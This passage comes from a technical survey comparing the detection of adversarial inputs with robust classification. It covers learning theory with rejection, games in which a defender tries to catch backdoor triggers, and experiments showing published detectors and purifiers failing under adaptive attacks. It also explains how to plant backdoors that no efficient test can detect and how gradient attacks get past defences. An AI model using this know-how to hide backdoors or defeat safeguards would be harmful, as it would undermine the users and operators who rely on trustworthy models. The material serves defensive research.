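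Limiting the attacker's computation can therefore help a detector or a classifier only if some problems in NP are hard on average. P ≠ NP is not known to imply that such problems exist, so worst-case results like Marro and Lombardi's are not enough to show such a benefit.

Hard problems of this kind are not enough to build signatures, which require one-way functions. As Degwekar and colleagues explain, average-case hardness in NP only requires a way to generate hard problems, whereas a one-way function requires a way to generate them together with their solutions. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a one-way function can be built whenever limiting the attacker's computation helps. For codes, Silbak and Wichs prove that if a code with randomised encoding beats the limits for unbounded attackers, it can be turned into a one-way function.

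Unlike the random-code detector, a signature-based detector also depends on its hardness assumption. If someone found a fast way to forge signatures, the detector would fail, and efficient attackers could change labels unnoticed. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported had always been present in the mathematics, so a detector built on one of the affected schemes would have been vulnerable from the start, although nobody would have known.

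## Learning theory: when flagging an input costs less than learning to label it

Learning theorists have studied rejection for broad families of labelling rules, such as halfspaces, which give one label on each side of a flat boundary. Their settings have no radius limiting how far an attacker can move an input. Either a test input can be anything, or the attacker changes the model instead of the input. Theorists have proved a gap between flagging and learning in several of these settings, but usually not the gap between detection and robust classification.

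### Rejecting arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a model called PQ learning. The learner receives labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled inputs from another distribution Q, which may be completely different. An unknown rule c from a known class gives the correct labels for both. The learner must produce a program g that may reject inputs and that satisfies, for a chosen tolerance τ,

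Pr[ g(x) = ⊥ ] ≤ τ for x from P

Pr[ g(x) ∉ {c(x), ⊥} ] ≤ τ for x from Q

If P is the clean data and Q the attacked data, these conditions resemble the two parts of DetRisk. There is no penalty for rejecting inputs from Q, because Q may have nothing in common with P.

Suppose c outputs 1 inside an unknown interval of the number line and 0 outside it. The training examples labelled 1 lie between 3 and 5, and the nearest examples labelled 0 are at 1 and 8. The learner can safely label everything except the gaps from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8, which it rejects. If every training example is labelled 0 instead, the interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner then rejects the gaps that contain many test inputs and outputs 0 elsewhere. It needs the unlabelled test inputs to choose which gaps to reject. Without them, an attacker could find one input that the learner mislabels and submit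 it over and over.

The data required depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number d of points that rules in the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. Intervals have VC dimension 2 because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither of two points, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class of finite VC dimension:

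1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs that the algorithm still accepts. "Many" means more than a share τ of the test set.
3. If there is such a rule, reject all inputs on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The correct rule c is always a candidate in step 2, so the algorithm cannot stop while h mislabels more than a fraction τ of the test set. It stops after at most 1/τ rounds, because each round rejects more than a fraction τ of the test inputs. It never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from P.

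With n training examples and n test inputs, the error and rejection rates are both about √(d/n), and no algorithm can do substantially better for every class. Ordinary learning achieves an error rate of about d/n. For d = 10 and a tolerance of 1%, learning with rejection needs roughly 100,000 examples and ordinary learning needs roughly 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee also holds against an unbounded attacker who knows h and replaces any number of test inputs. However, it limits only the share of errors in a batch, and it defines an error by the changed input's correct label rather than the original input's label. A classifier that had to label every such input could not succeed, however long it ran. Rejection therefore helps here for reasons unrelated to computation, as it does for the clean inputs 0 and 3.

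### The cost of learning what to reject

Step 2 of Rejectron is a form of agnostic learning, in which labels may be wrong in any pattern and the learner must make nearly as few errors as the best rule in the class. This is computationally hard even for simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that PQ learning needs something weaker, called reliable learning. A reliable learner also faces arbitrarily wrong labels, but it only has to avoid one kind of mistake. It must almost never output 1 on an example labelled 0, and must find nearly as many of the 1s as the best rule in the class that never makes that mistake.

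Their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier and separates the inputs by their predicted label. Among the inputs predicted to be 0, it keeps the true labels of the training examples and marks every test input as 1. It then runs the reliable learner on this mixture and rejects the region where the learned rule outputs 1. The correct rule c makes no forbidden mistakes on the mixture, and it outputs 1 on exactly those test inputs that the classifier wrongly labelled 0. So as long as many such inputs remain, the reliable learner finds more to reject. The algorithm treats the inputs predicted to be 1 in the same way, with the labels reversed.

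Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Both problems seem to fall between ordinary and agnostic learning in difficulty, as two classes illustrate.

The first class is parities, rules that label each input by a parity check. A PQ learner can reject every input that is not a sum of training inputs and compute the label of every other input by linear algebra. An agnostic learner for parities would solve LPN. On the random-code task, the PQ learner produces exactly the detector built from parity checks, because the label is a parity and sums of clean inputs are always clean.

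Parities give a computational separation between detection and classification only if the problem includes a radius. With a radius of m/8, the nearest codeword determines the label of a string outside the code, but finding that codeword seems to take exponential time. If there is no radius, the training data do not determine the label, so computation cannot help.

The other class consists of conjunctions, which output 1 when all of a chosen set of bits are 1. They are easy to learn in the ordinary sense, but PQ learning them would give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which output 1 when at least one of several conjunctions does. In a DNF formula with s conjunctions, each conjunction outputs 1 only where the formula does, and one of them must cover at least 1/s of the positive examples. A reliable learner could find a conjunction that does about as well. This is slightly better than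 guessing, and standard methods can combine many such rules into an accurate one. Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently has been an open question since 1984, so learning when to reject can be much harder than learning to label clean inputs.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to programs that copy an expert's actions and may stop when their environment changes.

### Rejecting the whole test set

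A learner could also reject an entire test set at once. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) calls this TDS learning. The learner must almost always accept when the test and training inputs come from the same distribution, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have an error of at most τ on the test distribution.

The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k coordinates. The learner rejects the test set if its moments differ noticeably from those of the training distribution, and otherwise fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data. With 100 coordinates and k = 4, it compares about 4.6 million moments. The method works for rules that lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared difference on the training distribution is small. That squared difference is also a polynomial, so matching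 moments keep its average small on the test data too.

TDS learning is never harder than PQ learning, and in 2023 it looked far easier. For halfspaces in d dimensions with Gaussian training data (each coordinate follows a bell curve), combining the moment method with an estimate of the boundary gave a TDS learner that ran in time d^(O(log 1/τ)). Every PQ learner known then took time exponential in some power of d.

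*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) closed most of this gap. When a test set's moments are too large, some polynomial p has a much larger average square on the test set than on clean data. Its algorithm finds p, rejects only the inputs where p(x)² exceeds a cut-off, and repeats. It chooses the cut-off so that very few clean inputs exceed it.

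Faster TDS algorithms still exist for some classes. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives one for intersections of k halfspaces, which check whether an input satisfies k halfspace conditions at once. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives one for constant-depth circuits, which combine bits in a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT. The table compares running times, omitting logarithmic factors in the exponents.

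| Class and clean distribution | Reject the whole test set | Reject single inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, correct labels, Gaussian | d^(O(log 1/τ)) | d^(O(log 1/τ)) |
| Halfspaces, some wrong labels, Gaussian or random bits | d^(O(1/τ²)) | d^(O(1/τ⁴)) |
| Decision trees with s leaves, random bits | d^(O(log(s/τ))) | d^(O(log(s/τ))) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces through the origin, Gaussian | 2^((k/τ)^O(1)) · poly(d) | d^(O(k⁶/τ⁴)) |
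| Constant-depth circuits, random bits | Efficient algorithm known | No efficient algorithm known |

("Efficient" is slightly generous in the last row, since even ordinary learning of these circuits takes a little more than polynomial time with the best known methods.)

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gap exists for learners that must work for every training distribution. The proof converts any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts the test set, its classifier already meets the PQ conditions without rejecting any inputs.

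If the TDS learner rejects the test set, it has distinguished m test inputs from m clean ones. Replacing the clean inputs with test inputs one at a time lowers the chance of acceptance by a constant amount over m steps, so at least one step lowers it by order 1/m. That step provides a weak test for single inputs. The algorithm divides the inputs by the weak test's results and runs the TDS learner again on each part.

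It keeps dividing the inputs until each part is almost all test inputs or almost all clean inputs, or until the TDS learner accepts it. It rejects the parts that are almost all test inputs. The procedure takes polynomial time but would be very slow in practice. For m = 1,000 and a tolerance of 1%, the analysis allows for more than four million rounds of division.

A Gaussian distribution restricted to part of its domain is no longer Gaussian, so the proof does not cover learners designed for one particular training distribution. There may therefore still be a gap for constant-depth circuits, but Klivans, Patel and colleagues note that nobody has proved one.

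The equivalence also shows that TDS learning of halfspaces is hard for arbitrary training distributions, since PQ learning is. The learner can avoid this difficulty if it can query the correct label of any input before the test set arrives. It then rescales the training inputs so that a noticeable share of them lie well away from the boundary, estimates the boundary, labels the inputs far from it and repeats the process on the rest. This procedure takes polynomial time, and the resulting program rejects only inputs that none of the rounds can label. Lange and Qiao showed in 2025 that such queries do not help in a related problem, where a learner must check assumptions about its training data.

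For some classes, even rejecting whole test sets takes a lot of computing time. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that TDS learning takes time 2^(Ω(d)) for monotone functions, whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. Ordinary learning of these functions takes time of about 2^(√d) for a fixed error rate.

A proved gap for constant-depth circuits would show that noticing something is wrong with a batch is easier than finding the inputs responsible. It would not show that detection is easier than robust classification, because DetRisk penalises rejecting clean inputs, while a TDS learner may reject a whole batch because of a few altered ones. According to Goel and colleagues, the moment test can reject a batch even when the two distributions are almost identical.

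### Flagging backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it give wrong answers on particular inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define this through a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f, with outputs 0 and 1, from a known class.
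2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that gives x* the opposite label but differs from f on at most a share κ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function it receives. A class is defendable at κ if some defender wins almost every time. The trigger must be drawn at random after f is chosen. Otherwise, the attacker could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender could do no better than guess.

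For defenders with unlimited time, the best possible chance of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · κ) )

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and Θ hides a constant factor. Reliable defence is therefore possible exactly when κ is much smaller than 1/VC. Halfspaces in 999 dimensions have VC dimension 1,000, so the attacker must be limited to far fewer than one input in 1,000.

The attack behind this threshold uses VC points that the class can label in every possible way. Changing the label of one point affects only a fraction 1/VC of inputs, and the resulting function is as plausible as the original. The defence relearns the function from about 1/(5κ) random examples labelled by the suspect function. With probability at least 4/5, f and f* agree on all of these examples, so the relearned function usually gives x* its original label. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and raises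 an alarm if the majority vote differs from the suspect function's label.

If a class is efficiently learnable, it is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can relearn the function quickly. The converse is false, at least when programs can consult a huge shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues take 2ⁿ random functions and give each a single exceptional input with an arbitrary label. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but the defender only has to check whether the input it received is the exceptional one. They conjecture that one-way functions would allow a similar example without the table.

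Decision trees show the same effect in a more natural class. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows branches to a leaf, which gives the label. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to count the checks the tree makes on an input and raise an alarm if there are too many.

For example, suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves and κ = 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Suppose also that x* reaches a leaf after a checks in f and after b checks in f*. Every input that matches x* on those a + b bits reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on at least a share 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs. So a + b is at least 40, which means a or b is at least 20. A random input needs 20 or more checks in f with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore raise an alarm at 20 checks. This gives a false alarm on at most 0.1% of clean inputs and misses a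 trigger only if x* happened to need more than 20 checks in f, which is even rarer.

This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples, but any learning algorithm needs many. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone.

These results show that flagging an input can be easier than learning, but not that it can be easier than labelling the input correctly. There are only two labels, so a defender who knows that f* is wrong on x* also knows the right label. Flagging is easy because the defender already has a function that is correct almost everywhere. In the main question, by contrast, a detector may reject an altered codeword without being able to determine which class it came from.

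### The cryptographic limit

Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites programs so that, given two equivalent programs of the same size, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was rewritten.

The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without the key. For f*, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at x* and gives no usable information about the function's value there. The program for f* stores the wrong bit for x* separately, and the attacker obfuscates the whole program.

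The proof compares both functions with a third program that uses the punctured key but stores the correct bit. This program computes the same function as f, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. Replacing the correct bit with the wrong one is also undetectable, because the punctured key does not reveal which bit is correct.

Since f and f* differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, a defender with unlimited time could win by relearning f. This resembles the label-coordinate tasks, which have a slow detector but no fast one.

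We don't yet know whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. One idea is to flag an input if some gate in the circuit receives an unusual combination of bits. Thomas Read found a counterexample to this idea. His backdoored formula differs from a simple one on a single input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination of bits at least one time in eight.

### Repairing answers without finding the backdoor

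*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to correct a model's answers without trying to detect anything. Some backdoors require this approach. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an unaltered one.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. We can compute x + y by choosing a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and using it again to add the results. The three calls involve random numbers, so the chance that any of them fails is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

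Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models whose correct labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. They compute an input's label from the model's outputs at random points related to it. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs is unlikely to have corrupted these. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they produce a full repaired model. Each method depends on the structure of the correct labels and is useful only if it takes less work than learning a new model.

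Their assumptions are almost the reverse of those in the defendability game. The attacker chooses the input but not the distribution, and the defender can run the model but cannot inspect it. The repaired label must be accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, but it need not equal the original function's label on every input. The impossibility result for circuits therefore does not conflict with these repairs.

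The repairs also do not make correction easier than detection in the sense of the main question. No efficient algorithm can detect whether the model contains a backdoor, but a defender who has a repaired label for a particular input can flag that input if the label differs from the model's answer.

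## Experiments with detectors and with test-time search

For natural images, no one has proved whether detection is computationally easier than classification, so the evidence comes from experiments. If images had a computational gap like that of the random codes, a good detector at radius ε could outperform every practical classifier at radius ε/2. Many published detectors have seemed to do this, but several turned out to be far weaker than their inventors had measured.

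### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr begins with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. (Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk, with or without detection.) Researchers would doubt the classifier, because the best one at the time reached about 79%. The detector sounds less surprising, but Theorem 4 would convert it into a slow classifier with the same 90% robust accuracy at 4/255.

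He then made the same comparison for 14 published detectors. Their inventors had tested them on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). Tramèr chose them partly because their papers gave enough detail to bound the robust risk with detection:

DetRisk(g, ε) ≤ FPR + FNR + Risk

FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. Risk here is the share of clean inputs that the underlying classifier mislabels. The sum can exceed the true value because it counts some inputs twice, such as clean inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector rejects.

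For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 that rejected 20% of clean inputs and missed at most 19% of attacks at an ℓ2 radius of 4. Its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean inputs. The bound on robust error is therefore 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier at radius 2.

A detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019 has a claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, which allows an attacker to change every colour value by about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. Exhaustive search would turn this detector into a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 75% at radius 1.45. The best classifier of the time, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had 30% at that radius. Either Miller and colleagues had unknowingly more than doubled the best robust accuracy, or their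 tests had missed successful attacks.

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers 2 to 74 percentage points better than any that existed. Slow classifiers might in principle be that good. Tramèr argues that the real limit is data, partly because adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones.

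Raghuram and colleagues' detector could not have had its claimed robust accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 8.9. That radius is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can usually replace a 4 with a genuine picture of a 9, which a detector should not reject.

### Adaptive attacks

Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks that ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the whole defence works and tries to get past all of it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a clean image and changes it in small steps to raise a score. Each step calculates how the score depends on each pixel value (the gradient), moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the score, and brings the image back within the radius if it has gone outside. In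 an adaptive attack on a detector, the score rises as a wrong label becomes more likely and rejection becomes less likely.

At least six of the 14 detectors failed against such attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed detectors by Grosse and colleagues, Feinman and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed detectors by Yin and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. The table uses Tramèr's figures to compare the original claims for these six detectors with the best classifiers' results at half the radius.

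| Detector | Images and radius ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
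| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Roth and colleagues' detector failed even though its claimed robustness was lower than what classifiers had already achieved. Tramèr's comparison can expose an implausible claim, but a claim that passes may still be wrong.

### Detectors tested adaptively since 2025

One recent detector has enough adaptive test results to redo the comparison. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave an ordinary classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the original labels of adversarial examples. The defence rejects an input if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. The verifier is therefore a robust classifier of sorts, but the defence uses it only to check the ordinary classifier's labels.

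On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the classifier mislabels 7.0% of clean inputs and the defence rejects 5.6%. Of the attacks that fool the classifier, 57.2% also get past the verifier. Tramèr's bound gives

7.0% + 5.6% + 57.2% = 69.8%

so the robust accuracy with detection is about 30%. The figure may be too low, since the bound counts some inputs twice. It may also be too high, because each attack aimed at one wrong label chosen in advance, and a real attacker could try all nine.

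Ordinary robust classifiers do much better than the detector at the same radius, even without the advantage of halving it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, published by Amini and colleagues in 2024, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 and labels 93.6% of clean images correctly. The 98 classifiers on the CIFAR-10 list at that radius have an average robust accuracy of 53.44%.

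To beat classification by more than the factor of two in radius, a detector at 8/255 would have to outperform the best classifier at 4/255. Amini and colleagues' model has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy, so its robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those figures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Vashagh and Razavi-Far, whose networks are small, but the classifier's lead of at least 45 points over their detector gives no sign that detection has a hidden advantage.

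Older kinds of detector did worse in the same tests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four of them directly, and between 98% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. One of the four was a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' detector, which measures how far a network's internal activations are from their usual values. In Tramèr's survey, the original detector had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 81% at 20/255.

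The new verifier also failed when the distance metric changed. At an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, almost the same as in Miller and colleagues' claim, 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10 evaded it. It had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, so this result is little evidence of what a detector trained for ℓ2 could do.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) report much better figures in *A Few Large Shifts*. Their detector relies on the observation that an adversarial change tends to grow suddenly at a few of a network's layers, while a harmless change grows more evenly. When they compared clean images with altered versions, at least one layer amplified the change beyond its normal range in 88% of attacked pairs and 4% of harmlessly altered ones. The detector has no clean original to compare against, so it uses small auxiliary networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and treats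 large errors at a few layers as a sign of attack. It also checks whether the output is unusually sensitive to mild transformations of the image.

Adding this detector raised the measured robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% in one setting and from 6.84% to 77.44% in another, under an adaptive attack that Yun and colleagues designed themselves. If 77.44% were the true robust accuracy with detection at some radius r, exhaustive search would turn a network with a measured robust accuracy of only 6.84% at r into a classifier with at least 77.44% at r/2. A gain of about 70 points from a test on internal activations resembles the claims in Tramèr's survey, so the figure can't count as evidence of a gap until other researchers have tested the detector with their own attacks.

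### Certified detectors and classifiers

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within the radius, so nobody can break it later with a better attack. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), both for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ distance:

| Radius ε | Certified detector at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 |
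|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures almost match, as we would expect if the only effect of rejecting inputs were to double the radius. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector is fast enough to use, unlike the one from Theorem 5.

However, certified figures measure only the robustness that current methods can prove, and true robustness may be far higher. The best classifier at 4/255 resisted all the attacks Tramèr used on about 79% of images, twice the certified 39%. A mismatch would not have been strong evidence of a separation either, because slow computation helps produce certificates whether or not it helps find labels. A slow program can certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the radius.

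A newer kind of certified detector uses the margin, the amount by which a network's highest class score exceeds the next highest. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* relies on the fact that an attacker who can move an input by at most ε cannot push it far past the boundary between two classes. If the network's scores change no faster than a known rate, every successful adversarial example has a margin of at most some number b, which is proportional to ε. Rejecting all inputs with a margin of b or less therefore catches every such attack. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the detectors with this full guarantee wrongly reject 35% to 41% of clean inputs.

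A cut-off of b/2 is enough for a low DetRisk. If a clean input's margin is more than b/2, an attacker has to use up that margin to change the label, so any wrongly labelled input within the radius has a margin below b/2 and the detector rejects it. Attackers may succeed on clean inputs with smaller margins, but the detector already rejects those inputs when they are clean, and DetRisk counts each as an error only once. Theorem 5 has the same factor of two, but it uses a search where this detector uses a fast calculation.

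For ordinary networks, the rate is unknown, so the detector has to estimate it. With a standard network at the same radius, this version of the detector wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean images. With an adversarially trained network, it rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of attacks. That network's robust accuracy with detection is therefore at most 67.8%, while the 20 classifiers in Bunzel's list for this radius average 76.36%. Most of the improvement came from making the classifier more robust, as one would expect if the two tasks are closely linked.

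### Purification as a fast version of the search

Theorem 4 labels a suspicious input by searching nearby for one that the detector accepts. Purification is a practical method with the same basic idea: it moves an input towards clean data before a classifier labels it. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images:

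1. Add enough random noise to the input to drown out the attacker's changes but not the content of the image.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in many small steps.
3. Label the result with an ordinary classifier.

Another kind of purifier is closer to the search in Theorem 4. It uses an energy-based model, a network whose output, called energy, is low for images that look like its training data. Starting from the input, the purifier takes up to 1,500 small, partly random steps towards lower energy. The same network could serve as a detector that rejects every input whose energy is too high, so the purifier in effect searches for an input that this detector would accept.

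Neither method has the guarantee of Theorem 4. Each follows one random path instead of trying every possibility, and nothing keeps the result within ε/2 of the input. If the path ends at a clean-looking image of the wrong class, the classifier will output that class.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences that do extra computation on each input, seven of which were purifiers. The defences made labelling between 2 and 518 times slower, and all nine were less robust than their inventors had reported. Yoon and colleagues had reported 69.71% robust accuracy for an energy-based purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the new tests measured 33.7%. The purifier took 176 times as long as the classifier alone. It did help, because the classifier had 0.0% robust accuracy by itself, but an adversarially trained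 network would have helped more with no extra computation per input.

Purifying inputs did not make an already robust classifier more robust. Three of the purifiers lowered its robust accuracy by between 1.0 and 5.5 points and required 40 to 407 times as much computation. A fourth, by Alfarra and colleagues, left its robust accuracy unchanged at 66.6%, although they had reported 79.2%.

Errors in testing a defence can be hard to spot. Kang and colleagues tested their defence, which adds a special layer to an adversarially trained classifier, on adversarial examples made for the classifier without that layer. The classifier already resists most attacks, and AutoAttack, which generated the examples, returns the original image when it fails, so most of the test images were clean. The defence seemed to raise robust accuracy from 53.9% to about 61%, but it scored 52.2% when Croce and colleagues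 tested it on images that had all been altered.

### How well DiffPure has held up

Purifiers are hard to attack because the attack can take too much memory. PGD has to work out how the final label depends on each input pixel by tracing the calculation back through every purification step. The standard method stores all the steps, so its memory use grows with their number. For the energy-based purifier, Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this method ran out of memory on their graphics processor after 150 steps. They instead recalculate each step when it is needed, which takes about twice as long but uses the same amount of memory however many steps there are.

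Earlier attackers had used approximations. A common one, BPDA, runs the purifier normally but calculates the gradient as if purification left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works reasonably well against simple filters but not against diffusion models, which alter even clean images substantially.

Randomness causes another problem, because the same image can get the right label in one run and a wrong one in the next. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, therefore purified each attacked image ten times. They report both how often the majority of the ten labels was correct and how often all ten were. The stricter measure matters when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. These are the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

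| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' original test, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| BPDA, average over 50 purifications (Du and colleagues) | 86.08% |
| Exact gradients, average over 50 purifications (Du and colleagues) | 41.76% |
| Exact gradients, majority of ten (Kassis and colleagues) | 39.45% |
| Exact gradients, all ten correct (Kassis and colleagues) | 17.19% |

The tests used only 510 and 256 images, so the percentages are uncertain by several points, but the differences between methods are much larger. Other purifiers fell further. Exact gradients reduced the robust accuracy of an energy-based purifier from 54.9% to 6.08%. MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, fell from a reported 92.67% to 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% on the stricter measure. Kassis and colleagues explain that the original test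 calculated no useful gradients because standard software leaves this kind of guidance out of the gradient calculation by default.

On this evidence, purification is much less robust than a well-trained classifier at 8/255, scoring 42% against the classifier's 75.28%. The same is true on ImageNet at 4/255, where Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34% for DiffPure with two classifiers, against an average of 46.69% for the classifiers in Bunzel's list. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or test-time search, so its lists contain no purifiers.

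DiffPure does better on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 77.65%, slightly above the classifiers' average of 76.36%, and DiffPure also labelled more clean images correctly. So a test-time search can sometimes compete with adversarial training without any prior training on adversarial examples.

It is less clear that diffusion purifiers owe their robustness to the search for clean data rather than to randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested them against an attacker who knows the random choices the purifier will make, and concluded that they depend on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove the attacker's changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often just smooths out the changes.

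Longer searches do not reliably help either. In *ADBM* (2024), a diffusion purifier using one standard sampling method had a robust accuracy of 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. With another sampling method, cutting the steps from 100 to five lowered robust accuracy from 45.83% to 31.25%. Purification can be fast where one step is enough, as in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), whose purifier takes a tenth of a second per ImageNet image.

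Some papers still report higher robustness for purifiers, but some of their figures come from the weaker tests. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% under BPDA, the type of attack under which DiffPure scored 86%. PurSAMERE's purifier is deterministic, which removes one source of error, but BPDA still approximates the gradient. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and uses a version with full gradients.

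Attackers can also change an image without keeping to a fixed radius. Kassis and colleagues made smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, limited only by a measure of visual similarity. This reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. In *TARO* (2026), a purifier that optimises the image directly held up better against this attack, while standard diffusion purifiers again had 0.0% accuracy. These results matter for deploying purifiers, but they don't help compare ε with ε/2 because the attack has no fixed radius.

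### Why failed attacks cannot prove a separation

Even if a fast detector withstood every known attack at ε while every known classifier failed at ε/2, this would not establish a computational separation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because someone may find a stronger attack. The bound for DiffPure fell by almost 30 points after its publication, although the defence had not changed.

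An attack can also fail because adversarial examples exist but are hard to find. The signature-based detectors described earlier are an extreme case, because no efficient attack beats them, yet their robust risk against an unbounded attacker can be 100%. So even if no one ever broke an image detector, that would support a separation only for bounded attackers.

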